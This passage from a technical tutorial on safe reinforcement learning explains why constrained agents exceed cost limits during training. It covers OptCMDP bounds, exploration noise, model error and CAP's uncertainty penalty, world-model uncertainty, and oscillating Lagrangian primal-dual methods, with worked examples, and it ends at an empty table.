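$$\bigl[J_c(\pi_k, M^*) - d\bigr]_+ \le \bigl|J_c(\pi_k, M^*) - J_c(\pi_k, \tilde{M}_k)\bigr|.$$

A policy can therefore exceed the limit only by as much as the algorithm misjudged its cost. Efroni and colleagues bound this misjudgment by adding up the model's errors at the states and actions the agent can expect to visit when it runs the policy in the real environment. A policy can go far over the limit only if it is likely to take the agent through parts of the environment it has rarely seen. Those visits also supply the missing data, so the model's errors there shrink as the agent returns.

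After $n$ visits to a combination of step, state and action, the error in its estimated cost is on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Errors in the transition probabilities matter more, because an agent that ends up in the wrong state may incur unexpected costs for the rest of the episode. If each step costs at most 1, an episode has $H$ steps, and an action can lead to at most $\mathcal{N}$ different next states, the main part of this error is on the order of $H\sqrt{\mathcal{N}/n}$. Over many visits to the same combination, these errors add up slowly:

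$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sqrt{i}} \le 2\sqrt{n}.$$

A hundred visits, for example, give a sum of 18.6, and four hundred visits give about twice as much.

It remains to add up all the combinations. With $S$ states and $A$ actions there are $SAH$ of them, and in $K$ episodes the agent makes $KH$ visits in total. The sum of the square roots is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, with $K/(SA)$ for each combination. The total is then at most $SAH \times 2\sqrt{K/(SA)} = 2H\sqrt{SAK}$. Multiplying by $H\sqrt{\mathcal{N}}$ gives

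$$\text{positive-part sum} \lesssim H^2\sqrt{S A \mathcal{N} K},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a further term that does not grow with $K$. Efroni and colleagues state the bound as $\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K}$, which is the same expression without the $A$. The omission looks like a slip, since the $A$ is there in their intermediate bound on the cost errors, and Provodin and colleagues include it when they list the result.

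Dividing by $K$ bounds the average excess per episode by $H^2\sqrt{SA\mathcal{N}/K}$. For a small problem with 20 states, 4 actions, 3 possible next states and 10 steps per episode, this bound is about $1{,}549/\sqrt{K}$. No episode can cost more than 10, so the bound is uninformative until $K$ reaches about 24,000. It guarantees an average excess of at most 1 after 2.4 million episodes, and at most 0.1 after 240 million. These are worst-case figures, and an agent may do far better.

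A faster variant in the same paper, OptCMDP-bonus, combines all the uncertainty about a state and action into one number and subtracts it from the estimated cost. Its linear program is smaller by a factor of about $S$, and its bound has the same square-root term. However, the term that does not grow with $K$ is much larger, rising from about 94,000 to about 800 million in the small problem above, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Efroni and colleagues also analyze two primal-dual-style algorithms that need even less computation, but they could bound only the signed sum for those.

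### Randomness added on purpose

OptCMDP explores by favoring actions it has little data on. Many practical algorithms explore more crudely, by adding random noise to the agent's behavior. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value might never discover a better one, so designers have agents take a random action in a small share of steps.

Imagine a path 50 steps long that runs beside a hazard. A robot that follows the path exactly never enters the hazard, so its expected cost is 0. During training, however, the robot makes a random move into the hazard with a probability of 2% at each step. The chance of at least one such slip is

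$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

If the first slip ends the episode at a cost of 1, the noisy policy has an expected cost of 0.64. This exceeds a limit of 0.25 by 0.39, although the policy without the noise is perfectly safe. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn about one policy from data that another policy collected. Such an algorithm may correctly identify walking along the edge as the best feasible policy, while the policy that gathers its data violates the limit in every episode.

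This violation does not shrink as the agent learns. After 10,000 episodes the positive-part sum is about 3,860, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes as long as the noise stays at 2%, even if the robot knows the environment perfectly. To bring the noisy policy within the limit, the designers would have to reduce the noise to about 0.57% per step, and the robot would then need about three and a half times as many steps to make the same number of random moves.

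The designers could instead have the algorithm evaluate the noisy policy, including its slips. The agent would then learn that the edge is dangerous for a robot that slips and would take a wider route if there is one. This reduces the training violation, but once the noise is turned off, the final policy is more cautious than it needs to be and earns less reward.

Some methods act at random for limited periods. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that draws one model at random, with probabilities that reflect the data so far, and plans as if that model were true. Early in training, it may draw a model in which no policy satisfies the constraint. The agent then chooses its actions uniformly at random until the next draw. If a strictly safe policy exists, the models it draws become feasible after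 on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ steps, where $T$ is the length of training. The random behavior therefore takes up a smaller share of longer runs.

In the grid experiments, the algorithm that assumed high costs also had random periods. Its training was divided into blocks, with block $k$ lasting $kh$ steps, and the agent acted at random for the first $h$ steps of each block. A run of $T$ steps therefore includes about $\sqrt{2hT}$ random steps. With $h = 1{,}000$, the setting for the larger rover map, that is about 45,000 in the first million. The original version, by Zheng and Ratliff (2020), follows a policy already known to be safe during those steps. Provodin and colleagues replaced that policy with random actions to make the comparison fairer, since the other algorithms had no safe policy to start from.

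### What the agent would have to know

Most people learn to drive without crashing first, partly because they know beforehand that driving slowly in an empty parking lot is safe, and often have an instructor with a second brake pedal. The agent in the two-action example had no such knowledge, and the argument there applies to any algorithm that lacks it. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a more general result by Bernasconi and colleagues (2022). Without further assumptions, no algorithm can, with high probability, satisfy the constraints in every episode and also bring its average loss of reward down to zero, even in simple bandit problems.

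To remove the need for violations, Stradi and colleagues assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy and that policy's expected costs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, start from the same two assumptions but show that the second can be relaxed. The policy has to be strictly safe because the agent uses the room below the limit to explore. If the limit is 0.25 and the agent knows an action that costs 0.05, it can try an unknown action with probability 0.21 and stay within the limit even if that action always costs 1. At this rate, the 185 trials from the earlier example take about 880 episodes and cause no violation. If the known action cost 0.24, they would take about 14,000 episodes, and if it cost exactly 0.25, the agent could not safely try anything new.

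Stradi and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. That is plausible for a parked car or an advertiser who can decline to bid, but less so for an aircraft in flight or a patient who needs treatment now.

With weaker knowledge, the agent can limit the violation but not rule it out. If it knows only that some strictly safe policy exists, it has to find one, and it may break the limit while it looks. Stradi and colleagues prove that this search can finish within a fixed number of episodes, so the positive-part sum stays below a constant however long training continues. In the two-action example, the agent knew that one action was free but not which one, and its total stopped at 0.25. Keeping the violation this low sacrifices some reward, though. They also prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more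 slowly than the square root of the number of episodes must have a regret bound that depends on how far below the limit the safest policy lies.

All of this concerns expected cost, so single episodes can still be dangerous. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues tested an algorithm that knew a safe action and kept the expected cost of its policies within the limit. It still took unsafe actions at least 8,000 times in 50,000 rounds. Their own optimistic algorithm, which chooses single actions instead of mixtures and started without a known safe action, took unsafe actions about 550 times.

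If every action has to be safe, the agent cannot mix safe actions with unknown ones, and it needs to know more at the start. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study this stricter requirement in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*. They point out that the agent cannot learn unless it starts with a set of actions known to be safe, and they prove that even this may not be enough, because the safe actions also have to reveal something about the others. If the risk of a drug rises in proportion to the dose, small, safe doses provide information about larger ones. But a robot whose only safe action is to stand still learns nothing about the floor around it, so it can never know that a step is safe.

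## Safe in the learned model, unsafe in the true one

OptCMDP goes over the limit partly because it plans with the lowest costs that its data allow. An agent that instead plans with its best estimate of the environment and checks every policy before running it can still go over the limit, because it has to check the policies in its learned model.

Model-based learning repeats four steps:

1. Fit a learned model $\hat{M}$ to all the data collected so far.
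2. Search for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost, $J_c(\pi, \hat{M})$, is within the limit.
3. Run this policy in the real environment and record what happens.
4. Add the records to the data and return to step 1.

The search in step 2 harms nobody because the agent tries out bad behavior in the learned model. It also saves data. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) matched the performance of model-free methods on simulated walking robots with 10 to 20 times fewer real training samples. But step 2 applies the limit to the predicted cost. The robot on the slippery floor has a predicted cost of 20 and a true cost of 30, so it would pass the check and still break the limit of 25.

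Refitting corrects that mistake. After enough slips, the estimated slip rate approaches 30% and the fast drive past the hazard no longer looks feasible. The search then moves to another policy, perhaps a route the robot has hardly driven, and the model may underestimate its cost too. An agent can therefore pass its own check in every episode and still exceed the limit in many of them.

### How far off the prediction can be

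Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the amount by which the true cost can exceed the predicted one. They call the result the cost simulation lemma. Their tasks have no fixed end, so they keep the total finite by multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With expected cost defined in this way,

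$$J_c(\pi, M^*) - J_c(\pi, \hat{M}) \le \gamma \beta \sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\, e(s,a).$$

- $e(s,a)$ is the model's error about where action $a$ leads from state $s$. When there are finitely many states, it can be the total variation distance, which is the most that the two models can disagree about the probability of any set of next states. It lies between 0 and 1.
- $w(s,a)$ is the number of times the policy can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$ when it runs in the learned model, with later steps discounted.
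- $\beta$ is an upper bound on the expected cost still to come, from any state and under any policy. It limits how much harm one wrong prediction can hide.
- The extra $\gamma$ appears because a wrong transition affects costs only from the next step on.

The lemma assumes that the agent knows what each action costs in each state, so the only errors are about where actions lead.

We can see why it holds by comparing episodes that start in the learned model and switch to the true one after $t$ steps. With $t = 0$, the whole episode follows the true model, so its expected cost is the true one. As $t$ grows, the expected cost approaches the predicted one. Increasing $t$ by one changes a single transition. Both episodes follow the learned model before that transition and the true model after it. Their expected costs can therefore differ only because the two models assign different probabilities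 to the next state, and that difference in cost is at most $\beta$ times the error $e(s,a)$, discounted. Summing these bounds over every $t$ gives the right-hand side.

In the slippery-floor example, the robot passes the edge once per episode, the model's slip rate is off by 0.1, and a slip has a cost of 100. Without discounting, the bound is 1 × 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the gap between 30 and 20.

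Usually the bound is much looser. In a 1,000-step task where each step can cost 1, $\beta$ can be as high as 1,000. An error of 0.001 at every step then gives a bound of 1,000 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1,000, the highest cost an episode can have. The bound is loose because it assumes that any error could make the model miss the worst possible outcome. A model that is wrong about which of two safe corridors the robot will enter gets the same penalty as one that is equally wrong about whether the robot will end up in a hazard.

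The analysis of OptCMDP sums errors over the states the agent visits in the real environment. Ma and colleagues instead use visits in the learned model, which the agent can compute before running the policy. The agent still cannot compute $e(s,a)$, because that requires the true model.

### Why searching makes it worse

The lemma holds however the agent chose its policy, but the way it chose affects whether the prediction is more likely to be too high or too low.

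Suppose ten candidate policies all have a true expected cost of 11 under a limit of 10. The learned model's estimate of each cost is off by an independent error that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no estimate is biased. A policy looks feasible if its error is −1 or lower, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that at least one of the ten looks feasible is

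$$1 - 0.841^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

The policies that pass have an average estimated cost of about 9.5, which is 1.5 below their true cost. The estimates are right on average across all the candidates, but far too low for the ones the agent would consider running.

With a hundred candidates, at least one is almost certain to pass, and practical planners compare many more. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues used a planner that simulates 1,000 action sequences in each of up to ten rounds before every decision. Because a single model simulates all of these sequences, their errors are not independent, which weakens the effect. If the ten policies in the example shared the same error, the chance that any of them passed would fall back to 16%.

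Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing it. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) explains that an optimizer that minimizes an estimated objective favors options that looked good in the data by chance. A more accurate model does not necessarily remove the curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the average squared error of the estimates shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but the overoptimism about the chosen policy stays above a fixed amount.

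The same effect occurs when engineers choose among saved policies by their test costs, but in that case a second test on fresh episodes reveals the true cost. The robot could simulate another million episodes in the learned model, but with a slip rate of 20% it would get a cost of 20 each time. Only more data from the real floor can correct the estimate.

Search also favors policies whose costs the model estimates less reliably. A policy with a true cost of 11 looks feasible about 2% of the time if the standard deviation of the error is 0.5, but 37% of the time if it is 3. An agent that ignores this uncertainty will therefore tend to choose policies that take it into unfamiliar parts of the environment.

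A safety margin reduces the risk of accepting an infeasible policy. If the agent in the ten-policy example required an estimated cost of at most 9, the chance that some infeasible policy passes would fall from 82% to 21%. A limit of 8 would reduce it to about 1%. But under the limit of 8, a feasible policy with a true cost of 9 would pass only 16% of the time.

A bigger margin is not always safer. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding 5 to the cost estimate led to more frequent violations than adding 3. It makes more sense to put the margin where the model is least certain. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), which studies treatment choice under a budget, reports that a margin proportional to the uncertainty in estimated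 cost reduces violations. It also notes, as a weakness, that the multiplier on the uncertainty has no units a decision maker can reason about.

### A penalty for uncertainty

Ma and colleagues call their method CAP, for "conservative and adaptive penalty". The conservative part replaces the unknown error $e(s,a)$ with a penalty $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

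$$\sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\bigl(c(s,a) + \gamma\beta\, u(s,a)\bigr) \le d.$$

By the lemma, the left-hand side is at least as large as the true expected cost, so any policy that satisfies this condition is feasible in the real environment. This holds for every such policy, including the one the search picks, so the selection effect cannot invalidate the guarantee.

For a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, Ma and colleagues use

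$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{S}{8\,n(s,a)} \ln\frac{4KSA}{\delta}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that satisfies the penalized constraint during training is feasible under the true model. The proof uses a standard inequality to show that the penalty is probably at least as large as the error everywhere. It allows each of the $K$ episodes a failure probability of $\delta/K$, which is why $K$ appears in the logarithm.

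The guarantee requires finitely many states and actions, costs that the agent knows, and a bound $\beta$ on future cost. It applies only when some policy satisfies the penalized constraint. Before the agent has any data, the penalty is infinite and no policy does, so CAP collects its first data with a random policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the two-action example, in which no first policy could be safe in both environments.

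More data alone may not solve the problem in a reasonable time. For example, in a grid of 64 cells with four possible moves, 30 rounds of training, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, the penalty is $u \approx 10.3/\sqrt{n}$. If a step can cost up to 1, $\beta$ can be as high as 100, and the discounted number of steps is also 100. If the agent has tried every move in every cell $n$ times, the penalty adds 0.99 × 100 × 100 × $u$ = 9,900$u$ to the predicted cost. No policy's true cost can exceed 100, but the added amount alone exceeds 100 until $n$ reaches about a million.

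Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the full penalty may leave no feasible policy. In practice they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $\kappa$ is a multiplier, and they adjust $\kappa$ after each round of training:

$$\kappa_{k+1} = \kappa_k + \alpha\bigl(J_c(\pi_k, M^*) - d\bigr).$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier $\kappa$ changes. If the policy's cost in the real environment exceeds the limit, $\kappa$ rises and the next policy must be more cautious. If the cost is below the limit, $\kappa$ falls, though never below zero. On the grid, CAP starts $\kappa$ at a value such as 10 and halves it until some policy satisfies the constraint. In larger problems, the agent cannot measure the expected cost exactly, so it uses the realized cost of one episode.

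This feedback counteracts the selection effect, because the cost of running the chosen policy is evidence that wasn't used to choose it. It also solves the problem of units, since nobody has to find the right value of $\kappa$ beforehand. However, it gives up the guarantee, because a multiplier that starts too low rises only after a policy has broken the cost limit.

### What the 2021 experiments found

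Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 randomly generated 8 × 8 grids. Each move had a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction, and the cost limit was 0.1. In each of 30 training rounds, the agent collected 500 steps of data with its current policy, updated its model and computed a new policy exactly by linear programming. The comparison versions kept $\kappa$ fixed, and with $\kappa = 0$ the agent used its model's predictions without adjustment.

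| Multiplier $\kappa$ | Policies over the limit during training | Final cost (limit 0.1) | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 0.097 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 0.094 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.091 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.45 |
| Adjusted by CAP | 0 | 0.098 | 0.49 |

In the top row, every policy was within the limit according to the agent's model at the time, but on average about ten of them exceeded it in the real grid. This number varied a lot between grids, with a standard deviation of 10. The final policies had an average cost within the limit because the model was accurate enough by then. Even when the average cost was below the limit, as it was from the second round on for the versions with a fixed $\kappa$, those versions kept producing policies that exceeded the limit on some grids.

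CAP recorded no violations on any of the 100 grids and still earned nearly as much as the agent that trusted its model. Ma and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theorem, but the theorem covers the full penalty and the experiment used the adjustable one. CAP averaged about 59 visits per combination of cell and move over all of training, far fewer than the million calculated above. The paper's appendix also reports that CAP's average return in the first round was higher than that of the best feasible policy, which Ma and colleagues explain by saying that the first policy may violate the constraint. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a count of zero violations unless the count leaves out the first policy.

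The second test set a speed limit of 152 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. This was half the average speed of an expert without constraints. Ma and colleagues compared CAP with two model-free methods, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which trained for ten times as long. The final figures are averages over the last ten episodes.

| Method | Training episodes | Episodes over the limit | Final cost (limit 152) | Final return |
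|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty ($\kappa = 0$) | 100 | 80 | 198 | 1,588 |
| $\kappa = 0.1$ | 100 | 70 | 180 | 1,774 |
| $\kappa = 1$ | 100 | 0 | 112 | 1,093 |
| $\kappa = 10$ | 100 | 0 | 5 | −37 |
| CAP | 100 | 1.7 | 144 | 1,456 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 151 | 1,437 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 203 | 160 | 1,591 |

Without a penalty, the agent was over the limit in 80 of its 100 episodes and was still 30% over at the end. By the end of training, the model was good enough on the grid but not here. Some of the excess may instead come from the planner, which looked only 30 steps ahead in episodes of 1,000 steps. A multiplier of 10 made the agent so cautious that it never learned to run.

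CAP broke the speed limit in under 2% of its episodes, compared with 11% for PPO-Lagrangian and 20% for FOCOPS. But a low violation rate during training can mean that an agent has learned very little. The model-free methods had no violations in their first 100 episodes because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit.

The third task was Car-Racing, where the agent sees only images of the track and must never let a wheel skid. With a limit of zero, almost any exploration breaks the constraint. CAP violated it in about 93 of 200 episodes, compared with 184 for the version without a penalty. Its final cost was 0.4 per episode, so even the last policies sometimes broke the constraint. A version with a fixed multiplier of 1 reached the same final cost with only 30 violations, but its return was 6, compared with CAP's 22.

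Other methods of the period dealt with model error differently. Zanger and colleagues used the model to predict how much the cost would change from one policy to the next. Their bound on the prediction's error is zero if the policy does not change, so they limited the size of each update. They also simulated shorter stretches and mixed in more real data where the model was uncertain. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, had the agent predict a range for its worst future violation and keep nearly all of that range within bounds. A backup policy took over when the agent could not do so.

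### World models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often call a learned model a *world model*, especially if it is a large neural network trained on images. Many such networks compress what the agent observes into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predict how that state will change with each action.

Underestimated costs remain a problem. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, trained several networks to predict future cost and compared three ways of combining their predictions. Using the lowest prediction caused dangerous violations, using the highest made the agent perform worse, and using the average worked best. Taking the lowest prediction is common for rewards, where it guards against overoptimism, but it makes cost predictions too optimistic. Even if five independent predictions are each unbiased with a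 standard deviation of 1, the lowest is on average about 1.2 below the truth. Latyshev and colleagues also found that short-range cost predictions were too optimistic early in training, when the data were unbalanced. On a navigation task, their finished agent had a cost of only 1.5 per episode, but it had accumulated a cost of about 66,500 during training, an average of 0.0133 per step over five million steps.

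Methods like CAP also need a way to detect when the model is unreliable. A common approach is to train several networks and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, as CAP did for Car-Racing. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a widely used type of latent model. Disagreement reflected the uncertainty of individual predictions, but it did not reliably reflect the error that builds up over a long simulation. The simulations tended to drift toward situations that were well represented in the data, where the networks agreed even as the simulation moved further from what would really happen. In those cases, an uncertainty penalty would shrink while the predicted cost became less reliable.

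Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They trained a world model on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks and found that its errors concentrated in situations with little data. They developed three signals that accurately predicted where the model would fail, and used them to decide what data to collect next. They could adapt the model to a new environment with as few as 50 real trajectories. The two results are compatible if thin data cause most errors but a long simulation can hide them by drifting back to situations with plenty of data. However, Hansen and Wang measured departures from the true dynamics, and predicting those accurately doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of constraint cost.

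Another approach compares the model's predictions with observations. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) had a simulated car cross a slippery zone that made it go 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The predictions of the model's networks differed no more inside the zone than outside it, and safety systems that relied on such internal signals let the car crash. Cao and Bansal instead measured the gap between the latent state the model had predicted and the one inferred from the latest image. When recent gaps were larger, their system used a wider range of possible states. It judged safety by the worst state in that range and steered the car away in time.

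The slippery zone was a deliberate change to the environment, but in another test ordinary training errors were enough to cause failures. A simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. A safety system that relied fully on the world model's predictions intervened only after the vase had tipped too far to save. When Cao and Bansal added disturbances, a system that treated every unfamiliar state as unsafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the arm stuck, much like CAP with a multiplier of 10.

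They also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a trash can. When the camera images arrived late, their method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative. However, it can react only after predictions have started to go wrong, and it has no formal safety guarantee. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video world model toward bad outcomes before the robot acts, which can reveal failures that the model's ordinary predictions miss.

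A 2026 review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, concludes that meeting a cost limit inside a world model does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly. Its evidence includes CAP and later studies in which constrained model-based agents still broke limits while learning. Wang and colleagues separate two causes that can look alike from outside. The model may underestimate a hazard that the cost function includes, or the designer may have left the hazard out. An uncertainty penalty can help only with the first cause.

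In their review, Wang and colleagues also discuss the selection effect, noting that a model's confidence can be right on average but wrong for the plans the agent selects, because planning favors the most attractive predictions. Measuring this effect directly would require recording both the model's confidence about hazardous actions and the actual risk of the selected plans. They found that few of the studies they cite measured both.

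## Violations that cancel out in the total

Even an agent with a perfect model can break the limit in half of its episodes. This can happen with primal-dual methods, which give the constraint a weight in the objective and adjust that weight during training. Müller and colleagues note that most modern deep learning algorithms for constrained problems work this way. The adjustments can make the agent swing between policies that are too dangerous and too careful, and these swings mostly cancel out in the signed sum.

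### A price on cost

Write $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected reward and cost of a policy under the true model. The *Lagrangian* combines them using a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost above the limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The constrained problem can be framed as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent then picks the Lagrange multiplier that makes the Lagrangian as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can raise the multiplier forever, and the agent's loss is unlimited. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than a multiplier of zero, which leaves the agent its full reward. The agent's best move is therefore the best feasible policy. CMDPs also have strong duality, so the value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to pick the multiplier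 first. An algorithm can therefore search for the right multiplier and the right policy together.

A primal-dual method repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy for the combined score $J_r(\pi) - \lambda_k J_c(\pi)$, as in ordinary reinforcement learning without a constraint.
2. Run the resulting policy $\pi_k$ and estimate its cost.
3. Adjust the price with step size $\eta$: $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\}$.

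The Lagrange multiplier rises after an episode that exceeds the limit and falls after one that stays below it, much as CAP adjusts its multiplier on uncertainty. *CSPO* (2026) states that the Lagrange multiplier "accumulates constraint violation over iterations". PPO-Lagrangian, one of the methods in the speed-limit test, uses this scheme.

### Two policies that take turns

Suppose an agent has two policies and a cost limit of 10. The reckless policy has a reward of 1 and a cost of 18, and the cautious one has a reward of 0 and a cost of 2. With a Lagrange multiplier of $\lambda$, their combined scores are $1 - 18\lambda$ and $-2\lambda$, so the agent prefers the reckless policy when $\lambda$ is below 1/16.

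If the Lagrange multiplier starts at zero and the step size is 0.01, the agent first plays the reckless policy. That policy is 8 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.08. This is above 0.0625, so the agent switches to the cautious policy, which is 8 below the limit, and the multiplier falls back to zero. The agent then alternates between the two policies every episode, exactly like learner B.

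With a step size of 0.001, each reckless episode raises the price by only 0.008. The agent plays the reckless policy eight times in a row, until the price reaches 0.064. Then it plays the cautious policy once, which lowers the price to 0.056, and it alternates between the two policies from then on. The smaller step keeps the price close to 1/16, but the cost still jumps between 18 and 2.

The best feasible policy is an even mixture of the two, with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 10. The agent never plays this mixture in any single episode. Even a penalty of exactly 1/16 per unit of cost would not make the agent prefer it, because every mixture would then have the same score, as with the robot's two routes.

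Many algorithms change the policy gradually instead of switching outright, but they can oscillate too. Suppose the agent plays the reckless policy with probability $q$ and shifts $q$ a little after each episode. The Lagrange multiplier rises while the cost is above 10, so it peaks just as the cost gets down to 10. Its high value pushes $q$ down further, and the agent becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls, but $q$ doesn't start to rise again until the multiplier is below 1/16. The system therefore overshoots in both directions.

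If the agent starts by choosing between the two policies with equal probability, the Lagrange multiplier starts at zero, and the multiplier's step size is a hundredth of the policy's, the expected cost swings between about 5.5 and 14.5. This calculation assumes small steps and the standard update, which multiplies the odds of each policy by an exponential of its score. Making both step sizes ten times smaller leaves the swings the same size but makes each one last ten times as many episodes, so the unsafe stretches are longer.

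Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, ran an experiment very close to this example. One action earned a reward of 1 and the other earned nothing, but the agent had to take the second at least 70% of the time. The best policy therefore takes the first action 30% of the time and the second 70%. Over 1,000 updates, a standard primal-dual method with gradual policy changes kept oscillating around this policy, even though the experiment had no noise and required no exploration.

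### Why the theorems stopped at the signed sum

The rule for the price leads directly to a bound on the signed sum. The floor at zero can only raise the price, so $\lambda_{k+1} \ge \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)$. Rearranging this and adding it up over all $K$ episodes cancels every price except the first, which is zero, and the last:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr) \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

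In the example with a step size of 0.001, the Lagrange multiplier is 0.064 after 1,000 episodes, so the signed sum is at most 64. It equals 64 because the agent has used the reckless policy 504 times and the cautious one 496 times. If the multiplier stays below a fixed value and the step size is $1/\sqrt{K}$, the signed sum grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$. A larger step size would tighten this bound but loosen the corresponding bound on lost reward.

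The positive-part sum has no such bound. In the example, it equals the sum of all price rises divided by $\eta$. The price stays within a narrow band, but it rises by 0.008 every second episode for as long as training lasts. After 1,000 episodes the positive-part sum is 4,032, and it grows by about 4 per episode.

A guarantee on the signed sum therefore applies to the mixture policy but not to any particular episode. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, attribute this gap to the optimization method itself. The policies oscillate, so a better proof would not remove the gap. Differences in reward can cancel out too. In the example, a reckless episode earns 0.5 more than the best feasible policy and a cautious one earns 0.5 less, so the agent appears to lose almost no reward overall.

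The notation can hide the cancellation, because a definition that takes the positive part after summing or averaging still lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) defines constraint violation as the positive part of the whole sum. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the "positive-part average constraint violation", which takes the positive part after averaging. Both quantities can be zero for learner B.

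The bound on the signed sum needs a price that stays limited, and *Slater's condition* is the usual way to ensure this. It requires that some strictly safe policy exist, though the agent need not know which one. Call that policy $\bar\pi$ and let $\xi$ be the margin by which its cost is below the limit. At the right price $\lambda^*$, no policy can have a Lagrangian value above the best feasible reward, which we can call $J_r^*$. For $\bar\pi$ this means

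$$J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi \le J_r^*, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{J_r^* - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the two-policy example, the cautious policy has a margin of 8, so the formula gives (0.5 − 0)/8 = 1/16, which is the correct Lagrange multiplier. A smaller margin makes the bound looser. When the limit is zero, as in the Car-Racing task, the formula gives no bound, because costs are never negative and so no policy can stay strictly below the limit.

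### Damping the swings

Efroni and colleagues left open whether a primal-dual method could have a sublinear positive-part sum. The 2023 paper on cancellation-free bounds gave a partial answer. Its algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, replaces the usual linear penalty with a term that grows with the square of the excess, and its positive-part sum grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the agent must already know a strictly safe policy and its margin, and must play that policy for an initial period. Halving the margin can make this period four times as long. For a race car, the known policy could be to drive very slowly and so stay on the track.

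In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller and colleagues removed this requirement by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau(\pi, \lambda) = \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) + \tau\Bigl(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\Bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and $\tau$ sets the strength of both terms. The first term gives the agent a bonus for randomness, and the second penalizes the opponent for a high price. The price rule becomes

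$$\lambda_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\tau)\,\lambda_k + \eta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr),$$

with the result kept between zero and a maximum. A small fraction of the price now leaks away in every episode, and the entropy bonus pulls the policy back from extremes. Together these changes act like friction on the pendulum.

The two-policy example shows the effect with $\tau = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.001, if the agent again finds its best policy for each $\lambda$. The entropy bonus makes the agent play the reckless policy with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(1 - 16\lambda)/\tau})$. This probability is 74% instead of 100% at $\lambda = 0.056$, and 44% instead of zero at $\lambda = 0.064$. The agent still plays the reckless policy almost exclusively for the first several episodes, but by the twentieth episode its cost has settled at 10.006.

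| Learner over 1,000 episodes | Signed sum | Positive-part sum | Cost of last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
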